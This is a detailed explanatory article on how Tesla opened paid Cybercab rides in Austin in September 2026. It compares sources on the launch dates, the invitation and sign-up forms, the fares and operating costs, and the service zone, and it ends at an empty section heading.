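# How Tesla opened paid Cybercab rides in Austin in September 2026

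## The Robotaxi service and the Cybercab before September 2026

On September 4, 2026, people in Austin, Texas, could for the first time order a ride in a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat electric car with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had given rides to invited guests the evening before, and it offered the car to everyone else through the phone app it already used for its driverless Model Ys. Of the 420 driverless cars Tesla had registered in Texas by then, 45 were Cybercabs, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026).

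The app belongs to Robotaxi, the ride-hailing service that Tesla has run in Austin since June 2025. (With a small r, a robotaxi is any driverless taxi, including those of Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market.) The cars run on Full Self-Driving, or FSD, software that Tesla also sells to private owners. Despite its name, the owners' version requires a driver who constantly watches the road, and Tesla labels it "supervised". When the service began, Insurance Journal's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025) explained that Tesla had promised an "unsupervised" version for the taxis, which would need no human driver. Seven months passed before Tesla ran any of the taxis without an employee inside, and even then it did so with only a few.

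### The car

A Cybercab's cabin holds little besides two seats and a wide touchscreen. Riders buckle up and touch Start Ride. They can then change the destination in the app or ask for a stop, but they have no other control over the driving. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes several ways to stop the car. The screen has a Pull Over button, and a Stop button in the ceiling ends the ride and connects the rider with support staff. Pulling the door lever up hard makes the car halt in its lane, or pull over if it is moving fast; Tesla reserves the lever for immediate danger.

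In June, Tesla gave fire and ambulance crews a separate manual, the *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), which classes the car as SAE level 4. SAE International, an engineering society, defines a level 4 car as one that does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped area, and needs no human to take over. Tesla's software for owners is level 2, which means the person in the driver's seat remains responsible. Crews can recognise a Cybercab by its gold colour, the cameras on its front fenders and the missing side mirrors.

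The Cybercab drives using only cameras, as the Model Y taxis do. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. On launch day, The Texas Tribune (2026) carried an Associated Press report stating that Tesla still had to demonstrate that cameras were enough to navigate streets safely and avoid pedestrians.

Unlike the Cybercab, the Model Y is an ordinary SUV with a steering wheel, pedals and room for more than two passengers. Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) reported that the app chooses between the two models by availability and party size. The wheel matters more than the extra seats because it let Tesla put an employee in the driver's seat on roads where it was unsure of the software. Tesla did this for highway trips in September 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Says Its Robotaxi App Now Open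 to Public Riders* (2025). The Cybercab has no wheel or pedals, so Tesla could not offer it to customers until it was willing to run taxis that no one on board could drive.

The missing controls also raised the legal question of whether the Cybercab would need an exception from federal safety rules. Every new car sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Manufacturers declare that their own cars comply, a system known as self-certification, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve models in advance. In September 2025, Insurance Journal still expected Tesla to need federal exceptions before it could introduce the Cybercab. A year later, NHTSA told Axios that Tesla had not requested one.

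### The pilot of June 2025

Robotaxi began on Sunday, June 22, 2025, as a trial with Model Ys, 10 or 12 of them according to Condon (2025) in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*. Tesla picked friendly riders: retail investors and social media influencers who would live-stream their trips, as Transport Topics' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* described. A safety monitor, a Tesla employee who watched the software and could step in, sat in the front passenger seat of every car. The driver's seat stayed empty, and riders could not sit there, according to Smart Cities Dive. Tesla also monitored the cars remotely and, according to InsideEVs (2026), sent chase vehicles along.

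The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, weather permitting. The app accepted pick-ups and drop-offs only within a service area of several square miles that left out the airport. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a flat fare of $4.20 on X that morning. Tesla later announced dynamic pricing for the Cybercab, with fares that rise and fall with demand. Within days of the Robotaxi launch, NHTSA was looking into riders' videos that showed cars speeding and breaking traffic laws.

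People without an invitation could register at tesla.com/robotaxi, which Tesla opened shortly before the first rides. Anyone in the country could sign up there for early access to a Model Y robotaxi once the service reached their area, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Website for Robotaxi Sign-Ups*. Registering did not book a ride, but it could lead to an invitation. Around July 1, Tesla sent out a second round of invitations, this time to people living in and near Austin, and many of them said they had simply filled in the form, according to Teslarati's *Tesla begins expanding Robotaxi access* (2025).

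The invited riders, the sign-up form and the $4.20 fare were all part of the Model Y service of summer 2025. Tesla's Cybercab page of September 2026 also lets people sign up, but Tesla's *Cybercab Frequently Asked Questions* offers them only updates.

### From invitations to an open app

Tesla announced on September 3, 2025, that the Robotaxi app was "now available to all", which in practice meant that anyone with an iPhone could download it and join a waitlist. Molla's *Tesla Robotaxi waitlist now open to all* put the Austin fleet at the time at roughly 30 cars, each with a safety monitor. The terms of use let people 18 and older ride alone and barred children under 13.

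The waitlist seems to have ended on November 18, 2025. That day, Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Access Just Went Public on iOS* (2025) reported that new users were getting access as soon as they installed the app, without needing approval. This date is less certain than the others here because it comes from users' reports collected by a site for Tesla enthusiasts, though Tesla's later instructions are consistent with it. In January 2026, Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi* listed only two requirements for riders, an iPhone and a Tesla account, which anyone could create. Teslarati (2026) reported that an Android version of the app was released on April 24, 2026.

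Five months after the June launch, anyone in Austin could download the app and ride. This was sooner than some sceptics had expected, although every car in the city still carried an employee. Condon quoted Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar, as saying at the launch that the service would count as a success once it was open to anyone in Austin, which he did not expect before 2028.

### Rides without a monitor

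Early in December 2025, Musk said that the monitors would be gone "within the next three weeks". Teslarati (2025) reported that on December 14 people in Austin saw two Model Ys on public roads with nobody inside, and that Musk confirmed Tesla was testing. Tesla gave customers the first unsupervised rides, with no Tesla employee in the car, on January 22, 2026.

In January, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that "a few" cars would run unsupervised and that their share would grow, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). Hurd pointed out that week, in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, that vehicles carrying safety staff accompanied these cars. Some later accounts, including Quartz (2026), say more broadly that Tesla removed the monitors in January.

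Tesla extended unsupervised rides to Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The service kept a driver at the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla lacked the permits for driverless rides. According to S&P Global's (2026) summary of a July investor call, Tesla's managers said the fleet had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities "without notable incidents". The service had by then covered about 2.4 million paid miles in total, so an employee had been on board for most of them.

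The claim about incidents is hard to assess because "notable" is Tesla's word and the mileage is small. The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026) reports that Tesla had disclosed 17 incidents across the whole Austin service between July 2025 and April 2026. In at least two, remote operators had taken over a car at low speed and crashed it.

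### The Cybercab reaches Austin's streets

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab on October 10, 2024, at a film studio in Burbank, California, where 20 concept cars drove guests around the lot. In January 2026, Musk warned in a post that production would start very slowly because "almost everything is new" in the car (Fortune, 2026). Tesla's factory near Austin finished a first production car in February, and regular production began in April. By July the company listed capacity there for more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, but cautioned that installed capacity is not the same as the current rate of production.

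The Cybercabs Tesla tested in several American cities that spring still had a steering wheel and pedals. At the end of June, the company posted video of a production Cybercab that had neither. The car was driving through Austin with a safety monitor in the right-hand seat. The Next Web reported that it was the first Tesla without manual controls on public roads. In July, employees began riding in Cybercabs, but only on the factory grounds.

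The next sign came from the state's register of driverless cars. Since May 28, 2026, companies that run driverless cars commercially in Texas have had to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles how many they operate. A registered car may or may not be carrying passengers. Teslarati reported that seven Cybercabs appeared on the register on August 31, alongside 269 Model Ys. A copy of the register in Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026) listed 45 Cybercabs by the next day, for a total of 314 cars. By the evening of September 2 the total was 420, and all the added cars were Model Ys.

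### Musk's forecasts and the fleet

Musk had been promising driverless taxis for "next year" since 2019. The forecasts he made in 2025 are easier to check, because a service existed by then and most of the forecasts included a number or a date.

| Musk's forecast | What followed | Forecast reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: probably 1,000 cars "within a few months" | About 30 in Austin in September 2025; 314 registered in Texas on September 1, 2026 | InsideEVs |
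| June 2025: hundreds of thousands of cars, if not a million, in 2026 | Just over 200 unsupervised cars in six cities at the start of September 2026 | Condon |
| July 2025: half the US population might have access by the end of the year | Service in Austin and the Bay Area only | Transport Topics |
| Autumn 2025: 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year | 42 registered in all of Texas in late May 2026 | Tesla North |
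| Repeatedly in 2025: unsupervised rides before the end of the year | First rides on January 22, 2026, in a few cars | Transport Topics |

Musk's closest prediction was the date of the first unsupervised rides, which he missed by about three weeks. He was far off on the size of the fleet. The first official count was 42 cars, which Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) compared with Waymo's 577 in the same register. About 30 of the 42 were running in Austin, according to tracking data that Quartz cited. Tesla had roughly as many there eight months earlier, in September 2025, though it had since removed the monitors from the cars.

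The number of registered cars grew from 42 on May 28 to 276 on August 31, or about 15 percent a week, in line with the double-digit weekly pace that Tesla had told investors to expect in July. More cars were registered than were in service, though. On September 3, the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker listed a little over 200 Tesla cars running unsupervised across all six cities, while Texas alone had 420 registered. Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 14 cities.

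## From the launch event to public booking, August 17 to September 4

On August 17, Tesla began choosing guests for the Cybercab's launch, two weeks before the first of the cars appeared on the Texas register. At that point only Tesla employees could ride in one. A small group of guests rode on the evening of September 3, and the next day Tesla opened the car to anyone with the Robotaxi app.

### The prize draw

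Tesla announced a prize draw for places at the launch event in a post on X, which Smart Cities Dive (2026) reproduced. The post ended "More rides = better odds". Under Tesla's *Cybercab Launch Event Sweepstakes Terms* (2026), every Robotaxi ride a person completed between the evening of August 17 and midnight on August 23 counted as one entry, with no limit on entries. Customers took these rides in Model Ys.

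People could also enter the draw without paying, by mailing Tesla a card with their handwritten name, contact details and date of birth. They could send as many cards as they liked, each in its own envelope, and each card counted as much as a ride. This let people who lived far from any Robotaxi city take part. Adults in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., could enter, except Tesla's employees and their families.

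Tesla planned to draw five winners on August 25 and give them 24 hours to answer an email. Each would receive a place at the event and goods worth about $25. Winners could not bring a guest and had to pay for their own trip to Austin.

The terms did not guarantee a ride in a Cybercab, but Teslarati's *Tesla is opening Cybercab rides to a select few* presented the draw as a chance to be among the first members of the public to ride in one. This proved right, since guests at the event could order rides, though the winners were less than a day ahead of everyone else.

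### The evening of September 3

Tesla picked the other guests itself. They received "Exclusive Access" emails and had until August 30 to accept, according to *Tesla's Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Hits Austin September 3* (Potter, 2026). In most states 18-year-olds could enter the draw, but guests had to be at least 21 and show identification at the door. Axios described the first riders as influencers and Tesla loyalists, much like those Tesla chose for its 2025 Model Y pilot.

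"Dozens" of Cybercabs were on Austin's streets that Thursday before the launch event began, according to an Associated Press report in The Texas Tribune. In an online video that afternoon, Musk called the Cybercab "the first car that is specifically built for unsupervised full self-driving". He did not come to the event, according to attendees cited in a Reuters report on GDN Online.

The event was modest for a Tesla launch. Tesla did not stream it and turned journalists away, according to Electrek's *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*, so most accounts rest on what guests said and posted, though an AFP photographer photographed a passenger leaving a Cybercab. Tesla's executives spoke for about 15 minutes. BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026) compared the occasion to an employee celebration with a short keynote.

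During that time, Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, announced that the Robotaxi fleet had driven 1 million unsupervised miles (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4*). Tesla had reported just over 380,000 in July, so the fleet had driven more unsupervised miles since then than in the six months before. Elluswamy offered the number "as a testament to safety", but a mileage total does not show how often the cars crashed. It is also little evidence about the Cybercab, because customers had so far ridden only in Model Ys.

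Guests could then take a Cybercab anywhere in Tesla's Austin service area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla set to open Cybercab rides to the public*. Elluswamy also told them, "It's open to the entire public." This was technically premature, because Tesla's Robotaxi account on X later announced that public rides would begin the next day. He probably meant that the service would work without invitations or a waitlist, not that anyone could book at that moment. Tesla still kept its ban on children under 13.

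### The opening on September 4

Tesla's post read "Cybercab rides open to public tomorrow 5pm CT". Teslarati and Alvarez both gave the opening as Friday, September 4, at 5 p.m. Central Time. The copy of the post in Qureshi (2026), *Tesla Cybercab Officially Launches for Public Rides in Austin*, is dated September 4, which would make "tomorrow" a Saturday, but the date stamp probably follows a clock several hours ahead of Austin's. The copy of Tesla's prize draw post in Smart Cities Dive is also dated a day late, August 18, although the draw opened on the evening of August 17.

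Tesla may have opened bookings earlier than it had announced. Qureshi wrote that the company had moved the opening up to 2 p.m. because of high demand. No other source mentions the change, and he published his article at about 1:30 p.m. Austin time, too early to confirm that bookings opened at 2. Either way, bookings opened on Friday.

Riders needed only the Robotaxi app and a Tesla Account, the same conditions that Tesla's *Robotaxi* support page had listed in August for rides in Model Ys. The Cybercab's rider guide, which Tesla dated September 4, also directs customers to the app and mentions no application or approval. From that Friday, anyone who booked a ride might get a Cybercab, though Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026) pointed out that riders could not insist on one.

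The opening was much faster than Potter had expected. On August 24, he thought access would remain limited after the event, because Tesla's earlier launches had pointed to small trial groups and slow expansion. The Model Y service was new in 2025 and took five months to go from invited riders to an app that anyone could use. Tesla added the Cybercab to that service in September 2026, when it was already open to everyone, so another invitation-only trial would have meant excluding some existing customers.

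### Why sources give two dates

The first rides by people from outside Tesla, all of them guests, took place on September 3, and public booking started on September 4. Many reports mention only one of these dates and call it the launch.

Some news reports came out too early to include both the launch and the public booking time. The Associated Press wrote its story on Thursday before the event, when the cars were on the road but Tesla had not yet said when the public could book. It described the timing of the wider service as unclear. Fortune ran the story on Friday morning as *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* (Condon, 2026), under a headline saying that Musk "launches" the taxis. Teslarati updated its article and headline after Tesla announced the booking time.

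Other reports, including Xinhua's and BGR's, dated the launch to Thursday, September 3, because Tesla held its event that day. Xinhua added that the car had "already begun offering limited ride-hailing services", which was true for the event's guests. BGR described the Cybercab as part of the live Robotaxi service.

Tesla's website added to the confusion. On Thursday a new support page already described Cybercab rides in limited areas of Austin, as Alvarez (2026) noted that day in *Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start*. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the service had begun, and Elluswamy's remark that evening suggested the same.

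In October, Potter wrote in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that paid rides had begun in Austin on September 3. This claim has the weakest support. Only guests could ride that evening, and according to GDN Online, Tesla had not specified when it would charge fares. For the claim, Potter links to his own preview, which he wrote on August 24, ten days before the event.

### Forms that did not admit riders

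No source shows that a form, waitlist or sign-up pilot gave people access to Cybercab rides in September 2026. Guests on September 3 got in through the draw or by invitation, and from September 4 riders used the app. Tesla did have several forms on its website, which are easy to mix up.

| Form | Who it was for | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi sign-up, from June 2025 | Anyone who wanted to ride | News of when Model Y rides would start nearby and, for some people in the Austin area, an invitation |
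| Cybercab "Sign up for updates", September 2026 | Anyone | News |
| Robotaxi interest form, from September 3, 2026 | Businesses, and individuals who wanted a Cybercab for commercial use | Contact from a Tesla representative |
| Cybercab order page, November 2026 | Buyers whom Tesla had invited | A place in the production queue, for a $1,000 deposit |

Of these, only the 2025 form helped anyone get a ride, and those rides were in a Model Y. Teslarati reported at the time that Tesla hand-picked people from the list, so signing up did not guarantee a ride.

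Tesla's wording helps explain why people associate this form with the Cybercab. The *Robotaxi* sign-up page, which predates the Cybercab service, offered updates to people who wanted to be among the first to ride in a Model Y and said the Cybercab would begin offering rides "in the future".

Some news outlets then used the Cybercab's name for the Model Y service. TheBlaze called the June 2025 launch a soft launch of the Cybercab and mentioned a new portal for updates on when it would reach other areas. Texas Border Business' *Tesla Robotaxi Nears Reality, But Not for Sale Yet* announced a "Cybercab pilot" in Austin and told readers where to sign up for news. Searches for a Cybercab pilot with a sign-up form will turn up these articles, but both appeared before Tesla offered the public any Cybercab rides.

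Readers could also confuse the Cybercab event with the opening of Tesla's waitlist for Model Y rides exactly a year earlier, on September 3, 2025. Insurance Journal reported that news under a headline about an app "now open to public riders".

### The fleet form

On September 3, 2026, Tesla published a form for people who wanted to buy Cybercabs or work with the company. Alvarez (2026) reported it that day, before the event, in *Here's the form where you can order a Cybercab fleet from Tesla*, and called it "quite hidden". Under the heading "Help us build our Robotaxi network", applicants entered their contact details, a company name and the region where they wanted to operate. They then chose between buying Cybercabs, providing "mobility hubs and infrastructure", collaborating on events, and "other". Alvarez took the hubs to mean places where the cars could wait, charge and be serviced.

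Despite Alvarez's headline, nobody could order a car with the form. It listed no price, delivery date or minimum number of vehicles, and Tesla promised only that a representative would get in touch. By submitting the form, applicants also agreed to receive information about Tesla's products and events. Electrek, in an article hostile to Tesla throughout, guessed that the form's real purpose was to collect sales leads.

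Teslarati's *Tesla hints its already prepping for Cybercab fleet orders* instead read the form as a sign that Tesla wanted partners to own part of the fleet. That could take a large expense off Tesla's books. Axios' *Entrepreneurs could hold the key to Tesla's Cybercab plans* compared the arrangement to Amazon's delivery programme, in which more than 4,000 independent businesses run Amazon-branded vans. Cybercab fleet owners would pay for the cars and bear the risk that they sit idle, while Tesla controlled the app and could change the terms or add more of its own cars. When Axios published the article on September 9, Tesla had not disclosed the Cybercab's price or how it would share revenue with owners.

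Electrek also objected that the form did nothing for people who already owned Teslas. Tesla had sold them Full Self-Driving for as much as $15,000 and promised that their cars would one day earn money as taxis. More than a year into the Robotaxi service, no private owner's car had done so.

### The first sales

Tesla announced the price in November, in an offer to a different group of buyers. On the October 21 investor call, Tesla's vice president of engineering, Lars Moravy, had said the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. Hogan reported in *'End Of The Year'* that every Cybercab built so far was going into Tesla's own fleet. Musk added on the call that Tesla would keep the great majority of Cybercabs.

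On November 13, Tesla began inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for personal use, Levin reports in *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*. The price, before taxes, is just under the $30,000 limit Musk promised in October 2024. It excludes the self-driving subscription, which costs $299 a month after the first month and is compulsory because the car has no other way to drive.

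In *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, Potter put the total cost over ten years at about $65,600 if prices stay the same. Buyers must also pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and can use the car only within Tesla's service areas, which in November covered parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. None of these reports connects the invitations with the September form, which was for commercial buyers.

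Tesla planned to start deliveries in Austin in December. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month, according to Levin in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. He said Tesla still had to finish the software owners would need to rescue a stuck car, which he expected in "a week or two". No source up to that date reports a delivery to a customer. Musk expected wider sales in 2027.

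## When Tesla began to charge and what a ride cost

Tesla was charging for Cybercab rides by the evening of Friday, September 4, within hours of opening the car to the public. It is unclear whether guests paid for their rides the evening before. In two price comparisons from the launch, a Cybercab ride cost 36 and 43 percent less than the same trip in a Model Y.

### The first paid rides

The best evidence for the date comes from Sawyer Merritt, an investor who comments on Tesla. He spent $92.51 on three hours of Cybercab rides, according to *Без руля, педалей и водителя, вдвое дешевле, чем на обычном такси* (Jin, 2026). The Russian technology site iXBT published that report at 11:58 p.m. Austin time on Friday, so Merritt must have paid by then. The 5 p.m. opening would have left him ample time for three hours of rides.

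Burnett (2026), in *The Tesla Cybercab is taking paid rides in Texas*, also wrote on Friday that the car was carrying paying customers. BASENOR's *Tesla Cybercab Is Live* (2026) dated the first paid public rides to September 4. BASENOR sells Tesla accessories, and its articles mostly relay riders' posts on X.

There is less evidence about whether Tesla charged for rides on Thursday. Tesla had not yet said when it would start charging, and BASENOR, writing that night in *Tesla Cybercab First Rides* (2026), was still waiting for the first published fare and thought the rides were part of a curated event. Smith (2026), however, wrote in *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin* that Tesla launched the car "for paying customers Thursday night". He also put the public opening on Thursday, a day too early, so he probably merged the events of the two days.

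One hint that guests at least saw prices is a Cybercab fare in *Tesla Cybercab startet in Austin* (Schock, 2026), an article stamped 5:05 p.m. Austin time on Friday, five minutes after the announced opening. Schock took the fare from an earlier article on the news site Not a Tesla App, so someone had probably seen a Cybercab price before 5 p.m., either a guest on Thursday or, if Tesla opened bookings early, a customer on Friday. But the app shows an estimated fare before the rider confirms, so seeing a price does not prove that anyone paid it. No guest seems to have published a receipt from Thursday, and no report explicitly states that the rides were free.

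### How Tesla set fares for the Model Y

In its Cybercab rider guide, Tesla tells customers to review the estimated fare but lists no rates. Outsiders learn Tesla's prices from riders' screenshots and from people who track the service, and most of this information is about the Model Y.

Tesla raised its flat fare from $4.20 to $6.90, then began charging by distance at the end of July 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Dynamic Pricing for Robotaxi Rides* (2025) gave the example of an 11-mile trip for $13.71. The site called this "dynamic pricing", although the fare varied only with the length of the trip. Tesla later planned to vary Cybercab fares with demand.

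Tesla then raised its prices twice in March 2026. On March 7 it raised the base fee from $1 to $3.25 and kept the rate at $1 a mile. Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026) linked the increase to high demand and to waits of 10 to 15 minutes. By March 17 Tesla had cut the base fee to $3 and raised the rate to $1.40 a mile, according to The Driven's *Tesla lifts Robotaxi prices by up to 40 pct* (2026). The table shows what a 6.5-mile trip would have cost under each scheme.

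| When | Model Y fare | 6.5-mile trip | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From June 22, 2025 | $4.20 flat | $4.20 | Sherwood News |
| Until late July 2025 | $6.90 flat | $6.90 | Sherwood News |
| Until March 7, 2026 | $1 plus $1 a mile | $7.50 | Tesla North |
| From March 7, 2026 | $3.25 plus $1 a mile | $9.75 | Tesla North |
| By March 17, 2026 | $3 plus $1.40 a mile | $12.10 | The Driven |

A receipt from Dallas supports the last of these formulas. Hareyan reports in *Day One Data From Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas* that Tesla charged $6.15 for a 2.25-mile ride when it opened its service there in April. A base fee of $3 plus $1.40 per mile gives exactly that fare.

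### The Cybercab's lower fare

Schock relayed a comparison that put one trip at $7.77 by Cybercab and $12.10 by Model Y. He wrote his article with AI tools, so the figures need checking. Under the Model Y formula of a $3 base fee plus $1.40 a mile, $12.10 pays for exactly 6.5 miles. A garbled number would be unlikely to fit the formula so neatly, though someone could have calculated the Model Y fare instead of reading it in the app.

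On a 6.5-mile trip, the Cybercab cost about $1.20 a mile and the Model Y $1.86. A rider saved $4.33, or 36 percent, by taking the Cybercab. Its fare was close to what Tesla charged for a Model Y before the March increases, when the same trip would have been $7.50.

Merritt found a larger gap on one 15-minute ride. The fare was $9.65 by Cybercab and $16.99 by Model Y, a 43 percent discount, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi vs. Uber* (2026). Because the discount differed between the two trips, Tesla was probably not just taking a fixed percentage off the Model Y fare. It may have used a different base fee and rate per mile for the Cybercab, but one trip of known length is not enough to work out either.

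A longer ride on September 9 makes it seem unlikely that Cybercab fares are just a base fee plus a fixed rate per mile. Joe Tegtmeyer, who reports on Tesla, travelled 19.4 miles by Cybercab in 57 minutes and paid about $1.41 a mile, or roughly $27.35. Under that formula, a long trip should cost less per mile than a short one because the base fee is spread over more miles, but Tegtmeyer's ride cost more per mile than the 6.5-mile trip five days earlier. It was also only about 9 percent cheaper than the $30.16 that the Model Y formula gives for the distance.

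BASENOR suggested that heavy traffic and the car's choice of route had increased the fare. Traffic could increase it if Tesla charged for time as well as distance, but no one has reported that it does. Tesla might also have raised the Cybercab's rates in those five days, or demand might have been higher when Tegtmeyer booked.

### Fares that follow demand

At the launch event, Tesla's executives promised "a first-class experience at coach price" but also said fares would rise with demand, according to the Reuters report on GDN Online. Notebookcheck's *Cybercab launch signals the end of human drivers* described the aim of this pricing as balancing supply and demand. When more people want rides than there are cars nearby, a higher price leads some to wait or travel another way, and the cars go to those willing to pay more. With so few Cybercabs, Tesla could run short quickly. The company did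 not say how far fares could rise or how often they would change.

Some riders may already have been paying more than the standard rates. Shortly before the launch event, Merritt took four Model Y rides totaling 8 miles and paid $27.25. Four base fees and 8 miles at $1.40 a mile come to $23.20, so he paid 17 percent more than the standard rates. Demand, a minimum fare or a rounded mileage figure could explain the difference.

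This would be a change from the previous winter. Obi, a company that compares ride-hailing prices, found no sign that Tesla raised its fares at busy times in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

No report up to early December describes a further change in Cybercab fares, but this is only weak evidence that they stayed the same. Tesla shows customers only the price of the ride they are about to book, so outsiders would notice a change only if riders compared similar trips and published the results.

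### Uber, Lyft and Waymo

The 15-minute Cybercab ride cost $9.65, and Merritt estimated that an Uber would have cost $21, including a tip that a driverless car doesn't call for. He paid $92.51 for three hours of rides and estimated that they would have cost about $200 by Uber. Merritt is an investor who follows Tesla closely, and he chose the trips himself.

No dated comparison of Cybercab and Waymo fares in Austin has turned up. The nearest is from Dallas, where Waymo quoted $13.93 for the trip that cost $6.15 in a Tesla. Hareyan attributed the gap to Tesla's lower costs rather than promotional pricing, pointing out that a Cybercab would cost about $30,000 and a converted Waymo car $160,000. But the Tesla on that trip was a Model Y, and the receipt doesn't show what the ride cost Tesla.

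Obi's study is much larger, though it covers San Francisco and predates the Cybercab. The company simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in November and December 2025, according to Sherwood News' *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*. The average ride cost $8.17 with Tesla, $15.47 with Lyft, $17.47 with Uber and $19.69 with Waymo. But Tesla's average wait was nearly 16 minutes, compared with three to six minutes for the other services.

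Tesla's San Francisco prices show why its fares may be a poor guide to its costs. Tesla had an employee at the wheel of every car there, yet it charged about half as much as Uber and Lyft, which also have drivers. Axios concluded that Tesla was probably subsidising the rides, as Uber and Lyft did in their early years. Obi's chief executive told Sherwood News that low prices helped Tesla gather data and get more people used to the brand.

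### Fares and operating costs

When Musk unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, he estimated that it could cost as little as $0.20 a mile to run and that fares could start at $0.30 a mile, according to Notebookcheck. The rider on the $7.77 trip paid four times that fare per mile. In July 2025, Tesla told investors that it aimed to run the car for less than $0.30 a mile. The Information reported in December 2025 that Morgan Stanley analysts put the cost of Tesla's robotaxi service at the time at $0.81 a mile, compared with about $1.43 for Waymo's.

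Whether a fare covers such costs depends on how far the car drives without a passenger. A robotaxi has to drive to each customer, return to charge and move to where the next ride is likely to start, and nobody pays for those miles. The table applies each estimate to the $7.77 trip and assumes that an empty mile costs as much as a paid one.

| Estimate | Cost per mile | Cost of the 6.5 paid miles | Empty miles the rest of the fare would cover |
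|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's forecast, 2024 | $0.20 | $1.30 | 32 |
| Tesla's target, 2025 | $0.30 | $1.95 | 19 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | $0.81 | $5.27 | 3 |

The trip would be profitable under almost any conditions on Tesla's own numbers, but on Morgan Stanley's, Tesla would lose money if the car drove more than about three empty miles for that ride. The analysts made their estimate before the Cybercab entered service, and the new car should be cheaper to run than a Model Y. It goes about 5.5 miles on a kilowatt-hour, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost less than 3 cents a mile. Tesla designed the car to last 500,000 miles, and if it does, the $29,990 that Potter reported as its price in November works out at 6 cents a mile. Tesla must also pay for cleaning, insurance, repairs and the staff who answer riders' calls, and spread those costs over the rides each car gives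 in a day.

Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* distinguishes between covering the direct cost of each ride and making a profit as a company. To get from the first to the second, Waymo would need cheaper cars, fewer empty miles and higher utilisation, rising from about 35 percent to Uber's roughly 55 percent. No such figures are public for the Cybercab.

The size of the launch discount also suggests that lower running costs were not the only reason for it. On the 6.5-mile trip, the Cybercab was 67 cents a mile cheaper than the Model Y. If a Model Y costs 81 cents a mile to run, a Cybercab would have to cost about 14 cents for Tesla to earn as much, less than even Musk's 2024 forecast. Tesla was probably accepting a smaller margin, or a larger loss, to get people into the new car, although it did not need the discount to fill 45 cars in a city where people already waited for Model Ys.

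## Where in Austin the Cybercab ran

In September 2026 the Cybercab seems to have served the same part of Austin as Tesla's driverless Model Ys, a zone of about 288 square miles. Riders found that the cars avoided freeways, and one reported spending 70 minutes on a trip that normally takes about 10.

### The zone at launch

On September 3 Tesla said it was offering Cybercab rides in "limited areas of Austin, Texas", GDN Online reported. Tesla uses the same phrase for the whole Robotaxi service in its general instructions for riders, so the wording does not indicate a smaller zone for the Cybercab. Wilson (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab launches as autonomous Robotaxi*, referred to a "geofenced area", which means an area with a boundary on a digital map that the cars do not cross. The Robotaxi app displays this boundary.

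Tesla enlarged the Austin zone from about 264 to 288 square miles on August 31, four days before public booking began, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab fleet grows in Austin ahead of launch event* (2026). This is the dated measurement closest to the start of public booking. The added area, in the north toward Pflugerville, included Mesa Park and neighbourhoods beyond the Domain, a large shopping and office district. Riders could start or end a trip there as long as the entire route stayed within the zone.

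Tesla's service area had included downtown and the area around South Congress Avenue since the first weeks of the service. Tesla added Austin's airport and its own factory in August 2025, according to *Tesla Expands Austin Robotaxi Zone to 173 Square Miles, Boosts Fleet 50%*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. Cybercabs may still not have picked up passengers at the terminal a year later, because a place can be on Tesla's map without being open for bookings.

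Several suburbs were still outside the service zone in September. Tesla added Manor in the east and Lakeway in the west in November, and Round Rock in the north in early December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Cedar Park joined at the same time as Round Rock.

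### One zone for both models

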